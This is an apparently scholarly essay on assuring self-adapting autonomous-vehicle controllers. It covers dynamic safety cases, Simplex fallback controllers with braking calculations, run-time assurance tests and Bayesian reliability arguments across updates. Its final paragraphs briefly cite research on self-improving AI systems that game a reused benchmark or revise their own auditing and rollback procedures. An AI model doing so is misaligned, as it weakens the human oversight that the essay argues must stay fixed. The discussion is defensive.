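| Design | Fixed before deployment | Computed during operation | Who or what accepts the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic safety case | Argument, measured variables, update rules | Confidence in the claims | The rules, or an engineer to whom they assign a task |
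| ENTRUST | Models, verified controller, template for the case | The best configuration and the proofs for it | The adaptation controller, or an operator for major changes |
| Conditional safety certificates | Guarantees and demands | Which guarantees currently hold | A matching program, using certificates that people approved |
| Continuous assurance framework (mostly planned) | Formal models, labelled claims | Monitor results, reopened claims | Tools for minor claims, people for critical ones |
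| Confidence updates for a learned component | Argument, indicators, thresholds | Belief, disbelief and uncertainty | Fleet operators and safety managers |

This matters because of an old criticism of assurance cases. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find some. She would rather they looked for ways it could cause an accident. The Nimrod safety case, mentioned earlier, supports her argument, because the people who prepared it largely assumed that the aircraft was safe since it had flown for decades.

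Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write in *Safety Cases* that supporters of safety cases have relied on theories of argument and on plausible, common-sense reasons. These reasons usually include the benefit of having an independent person read and challenge the case.

Automatic updating both helps and hurts the assurance case. PRISM rejects every configuration that fails in the model, where an engineer with a deadline might have been more lenient. If no configuration is left, the controller stops the underwater vehicle and stores the evidence. But people chose the requirements, the models and the template, and any wishful thinking in those choices carries over into every case the controller completes. An engineer who had to revise the case by hand after sensor 3 failed might also have considered what happens when a sensor delivers wrong readings at the normal rate, which the controller cannot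 do.

The number of cases is also a problem. If each of 50,000 cars reconfigures itself ten times a day, the fleet produces half a million completed cases a day. All of them will have the right structure and a full set of evidence, so an auditor who samples a hundred will probably find nothing wrong, even if every case shares the same false assumption.

One way to do this is to make doubts part of the case. A "defeater" is a reason why a claim, or the evidence for it, might be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, a stricter approach to assurance cases, requires developers to look for defeaters and record them. Developers must then refute each one with argument and evidence, change the case, or acknowledge the remaining doubt and explain why it is acceptable. Refuted defeaters stay in the record so that later readers can check whether the answers still hold. An entry such as "Version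 8 may be relying on an outdated map" would remain useful after an update, because an answer that was correct for version 8 may be wrong for version 9.

Developers can also use recorded doubts to decide what the software should monitor. Herd and Heinemann describe work by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, who derive monitors from possible objections to a case. For the underwater vehicle, the doubt about wrong readings could lead to a monitor that compares the sensors with each other. Ratiu and colleagues also add monitors that check the quality of the safety indicators themselves. The controller still would not identify new objections, but it could keep checking the ones that people had identified.

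This only helps if somebody writes down the awkward doubts. A team can fill a case with objections it knows how to answer, which would make the case look more self-critical than a traditional one without being so. It seems better to have the doubts written by people who gain nothing from the release, and to judge them by the problems they find. They may not need unusual imagination, since Habli points out that accidents are rarely complete surprises. The information usually exists, but it is hard to find or analyse, or nobody has given it priority.

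The purpose of the case could also change. Sujan (2016), who compared practice in six British industries, argues that healthcare organisations might do better to use safety cases to set out their risks than to show a regulator that a system is acceptably safe. An honest list of what could go wrong with version 8 would be harder to use as sales material. However, an authority still has to decide whether version 8 may drive, and a list of risks is not enough to settle that.

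It would be reasonable to let the car's software make restrictive changes, such as withdrawing a claim or lowering the top speed, immediately and without human approval. It could also switch between configurations that people had already examined, as ENTRUST does. But a claim that version 8 is safe to drive would need approval from a named person who does not work for the supplier and has read the list of doubts. This is practical as long as version 8 is a frozen model, because all 50,000 cars receive the same file and one thorough review covers the whole fleet. With online learning, a person could realistically approve only the limits that every car must stay within.

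## Is a simple fallback controller enough?

Version 8 may still make dangerous mistakes on the road, however carefully people check it before release. The trust assurance case includes a fallback controller to protect against these mistakes, under its principle of control through simplicity. In the example, this could be a short program that does little except brake. It helps only if it takes over early enough and braking is then the right response.

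### The Simplex architecture

The best-known way to arrange this is the Simplex architecture, which engineers originally developed to upgrade control systems while they were running. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated it on a process used to make semiconductors. The architecture combines an advanced controller that may be unverified, a simple verified controller, and a decision module that switches between them. In the car, version 8 is the advanced controller.

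In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose programmers have verified a slow sorting program but could not verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if it can only rearrange the list's items and a small checker confirms that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program.

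A speed command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no single correct speed. The decision module therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the car safe after the command. If so, it accepts version 8's command. Version 8 may still drive jerkily or waste energy, but it cannot take the car beyond the point where the simple controller can keep it safe.

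The Boeing 777 works in a similar way. Sha points out that its flight control software has two controllers. The normal one is sophisticated and was new with the 777, while the secondary one uses 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the conditions the secondary one can handle.

The simple controller also has to run when the car needs it. Sha requires proof that faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the simple controller, that it always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have assumed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the decision module, nothing will hand control to the simple controller. If version 8 used so much processor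 time that the simple controller started even one second late, a car at 20 m/s would travel another 20 metres before braking. Sha and his partners were working on putting the simple controller on a separate chip, where operating system faults cannot affect it.

### Recoverable states

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operational limits. A state is recoverable if it is admissible and the simple controller, starting from it, keeps the system in recoverable states from then on. A car 5 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but no controller can recover it.

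If *R* is the set of recoverable states, engineers have to prove three things about it:

- Every state in *R* is admissible.
- From any state in *R*, the fallback controller keeps the car in *R* indefinitely.
- The decision module hands over while the car is still in *R*, whatever version 8 commands before the handover takes effect.

In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) write the second condition for emergency braking as EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of states they consider safe. This means that emergency braking that starts in *S* must never leave *S*.

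This condition is often the hardest to prove because it has no time limit. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) calculate the states that the simple controller can reach until no new ones appear. To be safe, such calculations have to overestimate the set of reachable states, and the errors can accumulate so that the calculation never finishes. Verifying the simple controller and the switching makes up most of the safety argument, but Maderbacher and colleagues say that many papers on Simplex avoid the problem by assuming somebody has already done it.

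### Braking for a stationary obstacle

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the proof is short. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the fallback controller needs 0.5 seconds to take over, and the brakes achieve 5 metres per second squared. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the car needs

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

The braking car needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. This distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the obstacle, so if there is enough room when braking starts, there is enough room until the car stops. Standing still in front of the obstacle is also a recoverable state. An assessor can follow this proof in a minute, but nobody could prove anything comparable from version 8's weights.

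The third condition needs more care because version 8 is still in control during the half-second delay. If version 8 accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, the car covers 10.25 metres, reaches 21 m/s and then needs another 44.1 metres to stop. The decision module would therefore have to act at a little over 54 metres. For simplicity, we assume that version 8 holds its speed.

Now suppose the car's perception overestimates the distance by 10 metres. The decision module acts when the indicated distance is 50 metres, but the obstacle is only 40 metres away. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes respond, leaving 30 metres for braking. The square of its speed at the obstacle is 400 − 2 × 5 × 30 = 100, so it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. The table shows the effect of other errors if the decision module always acts at an indicated 50 metres.

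| Error | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|
| None | 0 m/s |
| Brakes achieve only 4.2 m/s² | 8 m/s |
| Distance overestimated by 10 m | 10 m/s |
| Both of these errors | 12.2 m/s |
| Distance overestimated by 20 m | 14.1 m/s |
| Obstacle not detected at all | 20 m/s |

In every row, the decision module and the fallback controller do what engineers proved they would do. A safety margin helps with some of these errors. If the decision module acts at 60 metres, the car can tolerate an overestimate of 10 metres, although the fallback controller will intervene more often when it isn't needed. No margin helps if the sensors do not report the obstacle.

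### Guarding the AI or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on the safety of AI. From the dependability perspective, engineers must understand every critical component almost completely. Since this is infeasible for AI, they trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler components. From the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to assure the AI itself, for instance through better training data, testing and analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby regard these perspectives as the ends of a spectrum and concentrate on the dependability end.

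The braking example partly supports the dependability approach. The proof does not depend on version 8, so it will still hold for version 9 if the update does not change the brakes, the guard or the guard's sensors. This is a great advantage for a car that gets a new version every month. However, the proof assumes that the distance it starts from is correct, and the collision at 10 m/s happens because that distance is wrong.

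A guard works best when it needs little information about its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain part of the airspace. Conventional navigation equipment can check the aircraft's position and steer it back. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track.

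A simple radar could measure our car's distance to an obstacle without AI, but Rueß and Burton mention that manhole covers can cause false radar reflections. A guard that brakes for every reflection would sometimes stop the car on an empty road, while one that ignores reflections from stationary objects might also ignore a broken-down lorry. To tell a manhole cover from a lorry, the guard may need a camera and a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system with such a guard "unassuredly guarded" because the guard depends on AI. Engineers then have to assure the guard's perception, which is the kind of work the dependability approach was supposed to avoid.

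In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona detected a pedestrian with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her, as Bloomfield and Rushby recount. A car at 20 m/s travels 112 metres in that time, more than twice the stopping distance in the example. But the Uber car's software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfectly verified braking rule would have been of little use if it had relied on the same tracking software.

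One response is to add a second perception system with different sensors and training data. If each system misses one obstacle in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same obstacle in one case in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation naive, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. If the second system misses a tenth of the obstacles the first misses, the pair will miss one in 100,000, a thousand times as many as the calculation predicts. Nobody can feasibly test whether the failures are independent.

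Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where a limitation system is meant to keep the plant within safe bounds before an emergency shutdown becomes necessary. In a car, an AI-based safety system could handle most problems smoothly, with a conventional emergency brake as a backup. The AI layer then needs only modest assurance, because its purpose is to make emergency braking rare. They also suggest several emergency guards for different conditions, such as radar with hard braking for dense traffic and cameras that look further ahead for motorways. An assured detector would have to recognise the conditions and select the right guard.

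The contrast between the two approaches is still useful if engineers apply it to individual claims. With a good guard, they need very little trust in version 8's choice of speed but a great deal in the guard's perception. "The guard never overestimates the distance to an obstacle by more than 10 metres" is much easier to test than "version 8 drives safely". But it is still a claim about perception on open roads, and Bloomfield and Rushby concluded in 2024 that trustworthy perception did not yet provide an adequate basis for it.

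### A warning before the intervention

In a basic Simplex design, version 8 receives no warning before it loses control. Trapp (2025) proposes a more gradual arrangement in *Resilience Revisited*. A "safety player" is responsible only for safety and acts as the last line of defence. A "counter-player" optimises the system's usefulness while avoiding interventions by the safety player. The counter-player receives an alertness value between 0 and 1 from the safety player, so it can change its behaviour early.

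Because the counter-player is outside the safety-critical path, it can use AI, data from other vehicles and information from the cloud. The safety player does not have to allow for comfort. Trapp argues that engineers otherwise tend to mix safety with comfort, and base the minimum distance on comfortable deceleration rather than what is physically possible. In his example, the braking distance falls from 24.1 to 9.6 metres. These figures fit braking from 50 km/h at 4 and 10 metres per second squared, respectively. The higher rate requires excellent grip, so the safety player would need a longer distance on a wet road.

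In the obstacle example, alertness might rise from 0 at 100 metres to 1 at 50 metres. At 75 metres it would be 0.5, and version 8 could respond by braking gently at 3 metres per second squared. The car would stop after about 67 metres, about 8 metres before the obstacle, and the fallback controller would not need to intervene.

The warning can even reduce the harm from the perception error. If the obstacle is 10 metres closer than the car's estimate, version 8 starts braking at a true distance of 65 metres. The car then hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s, compared with 10 m/s if it waits for the fallback controller to brake. But this works only if version 8 responds to the warning. The safety case cannot assume that it will, because the fallback controller is meant to spare engineers from having to trust version 8. They could count the warning as a way to reduce unnecessary emergency braking,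 but not as a replacement for accurate perception. Trapp's slides present the design as a concept and give no test results.

### Tests with learned controllers

Run-time assurance covers methods that check a controller during operation and override it if necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex design on a real wheeled robot intended for urban navigation. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The simple controller was a conventional path-following program with a faster version and a slower version that could recover from more states. Calculating the recoverable states took about 100 minutes for each version.

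Jäger and colleagues first ran tests in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. In each of 4,000 runs, they reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds. The decision module looked only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path.

On the real robot, the same one-step prediction failed, allowing deviations of up to 11.4 metres. The equations had left out effects such as wheel slip. In a more realistic simulation, ten steps appeared to be enough, but the real robot still exceeded the limit three times, by up to 11 centimetres. All three violations occurred when the decision module could choose between the two simple controllers, and Jäger and colleagues attribute them to direct switches to the faster one during a recovery. With 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.68 metres of its path.

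The tests with 15 steps included 70 interventions and no violations. This is encouraging, but even if the interventions were independent and representative, the true failure rate could still be around 4%. The proof alone also did not determine a safe switching point. Engineers had to test the real machine to find out how much its behaviour differed from the equations, and a car maker would have to repeat such tests for different tyres or brakes.

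Jäger and colleagues then let a controller trained by imitation drive the robot, with a prediction horizon of 12 steps. In the parts of the drive they evaluated, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, and no recovery took longer than 1.05 seconds. The decision module needed 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of the 50 milliseconds available in each control step, so computing time was not the obstacle, at least on this robot.

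A cautious proof may cover only some of the recoverable states, so that the simple controller intervenes too often. Maderbacher and colleagues address this with software that tries to prove during operation that a new state is also recoverable. If the proof succeeds, the advanced controller may enter that state in future. In simulations of a racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits, calculating the first set of recoverable states took about 20 minutes, and each later proof took less than a second. After the early laps, the number of new proofs settled at around 40 per lap.

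This guard is itself self-adaptive, but it changes only after a proof, which makes it much easier to accept than one that learns from experience. However, the proofs apply to a very simple model of a car, in which speed can change instantly, so a car at 20 m/s would need no braking distance. The method may well work with a more realistic model, but these results do not show how long the proofs would then take.

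Instead of switching between controllers, a system can use a safety filter, which changes each dangerous command as little as possible, or blend the commands of both controllers. Jäger and colleagues warn that filters can switch rapidly on and off near a safety limit, and that blended commands can cancel each other out. If version 8 steered left around an obstacle and the fallback controller steered right, the average would take the car straight into it. For a fallback controller that only brakes, switching seems better because it is much easier to analyse.

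### The X-15 and the F-15

The third X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft had an adaptive control system, the MH-96, which adjusted itself in flight. The aircraft crashed on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident in which a crew died on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

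According to NASA's timeline, Adams reported at 10:33:39 that the controls felt "squirrelly", and 22 seconds later that he was in a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30, upside down and in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. The aircraft pitched more and more violently and broke up.

The adaptive control system was one of several factors in the X-15 accident. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* identifies an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment as the first event and the control system as a contributing factor. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) finds that electrical, control and instrument failures affected both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions, and criticises the design of the pilot-machine interface. NASA (2015) reports that several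 of the anomalies, including the limit cycle, had been considered harmless within their own subsystems.

A Simplex design might have helped after the spin, if a decision module had recognised the oscillation and handed over to a simpler controller. But the aircraft would have fallen about 800 metres for every second the module took to recognise the problem. The electrical fault might also have affected the decision module or its sensors, since a fallback controller can fail at the same moment as the component it guards if they share a power supply.

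Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky take an approach closer to the trustworthiness perspective in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They reproduced the aircraft's behaviour with a detailed model of the MH-96, then designed an adaptive controller with a mathematical proof of correctness. The proof is possible because the controller adapts according to equations that engineers can analyse. It would be much harder for a large neural network like version 8.

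NASA later flew neural-network adaptive control on a modified F-15. The aircraft kept its conventional control laws and could return to them if the experimental ones exceeded their limits. Engineers simulated the failures the network had to compensate for, such as a jammed tail surface, so switching off the experiment also removed the failure. Simulating the failures was a sensible way to protect the pilot, but it made the fallback easier than it would be in a damaged aircraft.

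### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

Physical damage can make a good fallback controller useless. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure may change how the system moves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. In the braking example, a fault that reduces deceleration from 5 to 4.2 metres per second squared increases the required distance from 50 to almost 58 metres. A car 52 metres from the obstacle was in a recoverable state before the fault but no longer is, although neither version 8 nor the decision module has changed anything.

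Other people can have the same effect. If a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the fallback controller can only slow the car to about 14 m/s before it hits them. Engineers can prevent this by assuming that a pedestrian might appear at any time, but the car would then have to drive very slowly past every parked van. Any set of recoverable states therefore depends on a judgement about what other people are likely to do.

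An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). According to the same paper, engineers disagree about how much to prove beforehand. Some want to verify the backup controller thoroughly, while others make no assumptions about it. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) takes the second approach and checks during operation whether the backup's plan is safe. This avoids a difficult proof, but if the check finds no safe plan, the aircraft needs an earlier plan that still works.

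Stopping a car isn't always safe. It may be on a level crossing, in a burning tunnel, or in the fast lane of a motorway with a lorry close behind. Bloomfield and Rushby report that San Francisco recorded dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency services. They also describe an accident there in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the victim for several yards. A car must stay still after such a collision, but it must move off a level crossing. A fallback controller that has to tell these situations apart needs much of the perception and judgement that made version 8 hard to assure.

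Emergency braking also addresses only some of the dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions, but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A car might have to accelerate or steer to avoid a sideways collision, and the simple proof about stopping distances would not apply.

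The car can avoid some of these situations by making sure in advance that it will have a safe place to stop. For example, it could wait in front of a level crossing until there is room on the other side, so that the fallback controller never has to stop on the tracks. The decision module would then have to check both that the car can stop in time and that it can safely remain where it stops. If it cannot establish both, it should keep the car off that stretch of road, even if version 8 could probably have driven it safely.

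## How much is old evidence worth after a change?

A fallback controller that only brakes cannot protect the car everywhere, so version 8 itself must rarely make dangerous mistakes. Engineers can estimate how often it makes them by letting it drive and counting them. But a reliable estimate takes a long time, and by then the supplier may have released version 9.

### The cost of starting again

Suppose a component makes a dangerous mistake with probability *p* on each journey, independently of all other journeys. It then completes *n* journeys without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is at most 5% and the component nevertheless completes them all, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below *p*. They therefore need

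(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 journeys (*p* = 0.0001), engineers need about 30,000 journeys without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 in total.

Suppose a test fleet makes 1,000 journeys a day and every update resets the count to zero. Version 8 then needs 30 days of testing, and with monthly updates, version 9 arrives just as version 8 is ready. For a limit of one failure in 100,000 journeys, the test takes 300 days, so each version is replaced before it can finish. Deaths are rarer still, at about one per 100 million miles driven in the United States. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that automated cars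 would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher.

Even these numbers hold only if the journeys are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If the 30,000 journeys consist of 300 routes, each driven 100 times in the same weather, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent journeys, which would support a limit of only 1%. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), even identifies scenarios in which a record without failures gives less confidence than a record with some, possibly because a flawless record can be a sign that the tests kept repeating each other.

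Replaying recorded journeys is faster than driving, but it also makes it easy to test many versions, one of which may pass by chance. Suppose the supplier has 20 candidates that each fail on average once in 10,000 journeys. Each has a 5% chance of completing a 30,000-journey test without failing, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the supplier could release that one with a report showing no failures. To keep the chance that any of them passes at 5%, the test would have to be about 60,000 journeys long. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in AI agents that reuse the same benchmark to decide which changes to themselves to keep.

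### Ten updates later

Resetting the count seems wasteful if version 8 differs only slightly from version 7. Yet IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They object that small changes rarely reduce reliability radically, so the old evidence is still relevant, if a little less so. It is hard to work out how much less relevant it becomes.

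An assessor could simply combine confidence in the starting version with confidence in each update. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that version 7 is safe enough, and 90% confident that each update is no worse than its predecessor. Both figures have to be probabilities that the claims are true, which the classical test above does not provide. If the doubts are independent, the confidence that version 7 was safe enough and that none of the next ten updates made the system worse is 0.95 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 33%.

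If the doubts cannot be assumed independent, the guaranteed confidence is zero, because they add up to 5% + 10 × 10% = 105% and may not overlap. For instance, an assessor may know that exactly one of the ten updates did harm but not which one. Each update is then 90% likely to be harmless, but it is certain that not all ten are. In the most favourable case, where all the doubts come from the same source, such as one simulator that the supplier used throughout, the confidence is 90%.

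| Confidence in each update | 10 updates, independent doubts | 10 updates, guaranteed | 120 updates, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 86% | 85% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 94% | 83% |

At a confidence of 33%, the argument from the earlier versions no longer provides much support, and an assessor would need new evidence. This does not mean that version 17 has a 67% probability of being unsafe, because a harmful update may have done only slight harm, or a later one may have repaired it.

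With 99.9% confidence in each update, the old evidence remains useful much longer, even through ten years of monthly updates. But the supplier's track record could hardly justify that figure. By the 3/*p* rule, three years of monthly updates with none harmful would show only that fewer than about 8% of such updates are harmful. Showing that fewer than 0.1% are harmful would take 3,000 updates, or 250 years. The supplier would also have to find out whether each update had done harm, which is the original problem.

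A claim this strong has to be justified by the kind of change. In one of the best cases that Salako and colleagues describe, engineers add an independent safety monitor to a system. The new system can fail only where the old one would have failed too, so its failure probability cannot be higher than the old one's, whatever that was. In the car, a thermometer that can only lower the speed that version 7 chooses might come close to this. Some doubt remains because added safety devices occasionally do harm.

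Retraining a neural network offers no such guarantee. In the earlier wet-bends example, version 8 failed on fewer bends than version 7, but 40 of its 50 failures were new. Bishop and colleagues point out that attempts to repair a learned system may only make its failure probability fluctuate, without any clear downward trend.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Researchers at City, University of London, and their colleagues have worked out more carefully how much old evidence is worth. They use Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown failure probability, and updates it with evidence. Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about it that they can defend. It then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior compatible with those statements would give.

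For a single version, suppose the assessor has a prior confidence *θ* that the failure probability is at most *ε*, the engineers' goal. The worst prior puts this share exactly at *ε* and the rest just above the required limit *p*, where a violation is hardest to notice. After *n* failure-free journeys, the guaranteed confidence that the version meets the limit is

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

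About 7,500 journeys are enough for 95% confidence if *θ* is 90%, the goal is one failure in a million journeys and the limit is one in 10,000. The classical rule requires 30,000. In an example from Salako and colleagues with a limit of one in 100 million, 75.5 million failure-free runs are enough, instead of about 300 million. The reduction comes entirely from the prior confidence, so it depends on how well that confidence is justified.

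Trying to be cautious without such a calculation can fail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that no single prior is the worst for every question, so a prior that is pessimistic about one quantity may be optimistic about another.

Evidence about the old version bears on the new one through a claim that the new one is no worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) first considers a new system that nobody has tested, replacing one whose failure probability *p* is known exactly. If the assessor has confidence *c* in the claim, the new system's expected failure probability can be as high as 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*. With *p* = 0.0001 and *c* = 90%, this is about 10%, because the new system might fail on every journey if the claim is false. Even with *c* = 99.9%, the figure is 0.0011, eleven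 times the old failure probability.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one, even if the new one is certainly better. Suppose version 7 is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one journey in ten. A hundred failure-free journeys would then practically prove it perfect. If the possible fault in version 8 causes only one failure in 10,000 journeys, version 8 is certainly no worse, but a hundred failure-free journeys would show hardly anything about whether the fault is there. An assessor who used version 7's prior would underestimate version 8's expected failure probability after those journeys almost twentyfold.

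More good experience with the old version can even lower the guaranteed confidence in the new one. Suppose the claim of improvement is that systems built with newer methods are better than older ones in 95% of cases. If the old system turns out to be exceptionally safe, the new one may well be among the 5% that are not better. In one scenario that Salako and colleagues calculate, the guaranteed confidence in the new version peaks after 460 million failure-free runs of the old one and then declines.

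Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this with a stronger claim, which they call unconditional improvement. Whatever the true failure probability of the old version, the new one is no worse with probability *φ*. This suits a change that corrects a known weakness, if an analysis has shown that the new design is safer and the only doubt is whether that analysis contains a mistake. Their theorem makes several assumptions:

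- Journeys are independent, and each version has a constant failure probability.
- Neither version has failed so far.
- The assessor has the same prior confidence *θ* that each version meets the engineering goal, and *φ* is larger than *θ*.
- The unconditional claim of improvement holds with probability *φ*.

As the number of failure-free journeys with the old version grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence in the new version approaches

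*φ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*φ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *φ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ],

where *n* counts only journeys with the new version. This is the formula for a single version with *φ* in place of *θ*. Suppose *θ* is 70% and *φ* is 90%, with the same goal and limit as before. Without the old version's record, version 8 would need about 21,000 failure-free journeys for 95% confidence. With an unlimited record, it needs about 7,500, so the old evidence saves almost two thirds of the testing.

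On the day of release, *n* is zero and the formula reduces to *φ*. Even a billion flawless journeys with version 7 would not raise the guaranteed confidence in version 8 above 90%. So once version 7 has a good record, the car maker gains more from better evidence about the change than from driving version 7 further.

After release, the new version's own record soon matters more than the old evidence, at least for a limit of one failure in 10,000 journeys, because the fleet of 50,000 cars makes 100,000 journeys a day. This isn't true for fatal accidents, which are judged over 275 million miles. If a journey averages ten miles, the fleet drives 30 million miles a month and would take about nine months to cover that distance, so monthly updates would always interrupt the count.

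The record also has to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. They find that if logs count failures without separating the two, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be conservative. An update could make this worse by replacing four needless interventions with four missed obstacles, since the total number of failures would stay the same.

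### Releasing a version in stages

A car maker can also limit how many cars depend on a new version while its record is short. Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast that number may grow. They start from a prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, then work out how much more it can operate before the guaranteed probability of no accident falls below a required level. With a prior confidence of 90% and a required level of 95%, the further operation allowed is three times what the system has already completed without an accident.

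A fleet of constant size that has driven for a year without an accident could thus drive for another three years. If the fleet grows steadily from nothing, it would complete the same amount of operation in only one more year, because more cars would be driving.

For version 8, the car maker might begin with 100 cars, which make 1,400 journeys in the first week. If nothing goes wrong, it could use 300 cars in the second week, then 1,200, 4,800 and 19,200, and reach all 50,000 in the sixth. But version 9 would arrive in the fifth week, so the car maker would have to skip some updates or expand faster than the calculation allows.

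The method also starts from a generous assumption, because Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have much confidence that a car for public roads is completely free of dangerous faults. They use the method for such cars only as an approximation during a short early period, assuming that neither the car nor its use changes. A single accident would remove all the confidence it provides. They suggest that evidence from earlier versions could still count if somebody convincingly shows that each update does no harm, but they had not yet combined the two calculations.

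The first stage mainly detects gross faults. If version 8 fails once in 1,000 journeys, the chance of a failure in the first 1,400 is 75%, but if it fails once in 10,000, the chance is only 13%. Starting small limits how many people a bad version can injure, but it does not reduce the risk to anyone in or near the first 100 cars, who have to rely on the stopping limit and the fallback controller for protection.

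### Assuring the process of change

If nobody can examine every version thoroughly, an assessor might examine the process that produces and releases the versions. For the car, such a process could look like this, again with invented details:

- Permitted changes: An update may replace the weights of the speed-control network. It may not alter the stopping limit, the runtime monitor, the fallback controller or the release rules.
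- Regression tests: The new version repeats every test that earlier versions passed, and also drives 30,000 recorded journeys that the supplier has never seen.
- Staged release: The number of cars grows only while accidents, close passes and late braking stay within fixed limits.
- Human approval: An independent engineer approves the version before the first stage and again before it reaches more than 1,000 cars.
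- Rollback: Every car keeps the previous version and can return to it while parked. If a car has to stop using the new version on the road, the fallback controller takes over first.

These measures work best together. Restricting the permitted changes makes regression tests more informative because fewer things can have gone wrong, and staged release lets the supplier roll back a faulty update before most cars have it. But the assessor's confidence applies only to this process, so if the supplier replaces its simulator or shortens the first stage, the earlier updates provide less evidence about the next one.

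Researchers have made similar proposals for AI systems that modify themselves. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that restrict which updates a system may make and check each one before later versions can inherit it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds that a system which can also revise its own auditing or rollback procedures may weaken the oversight of all later changes. This is a reason to prevent any update to the car from changing the release rules.

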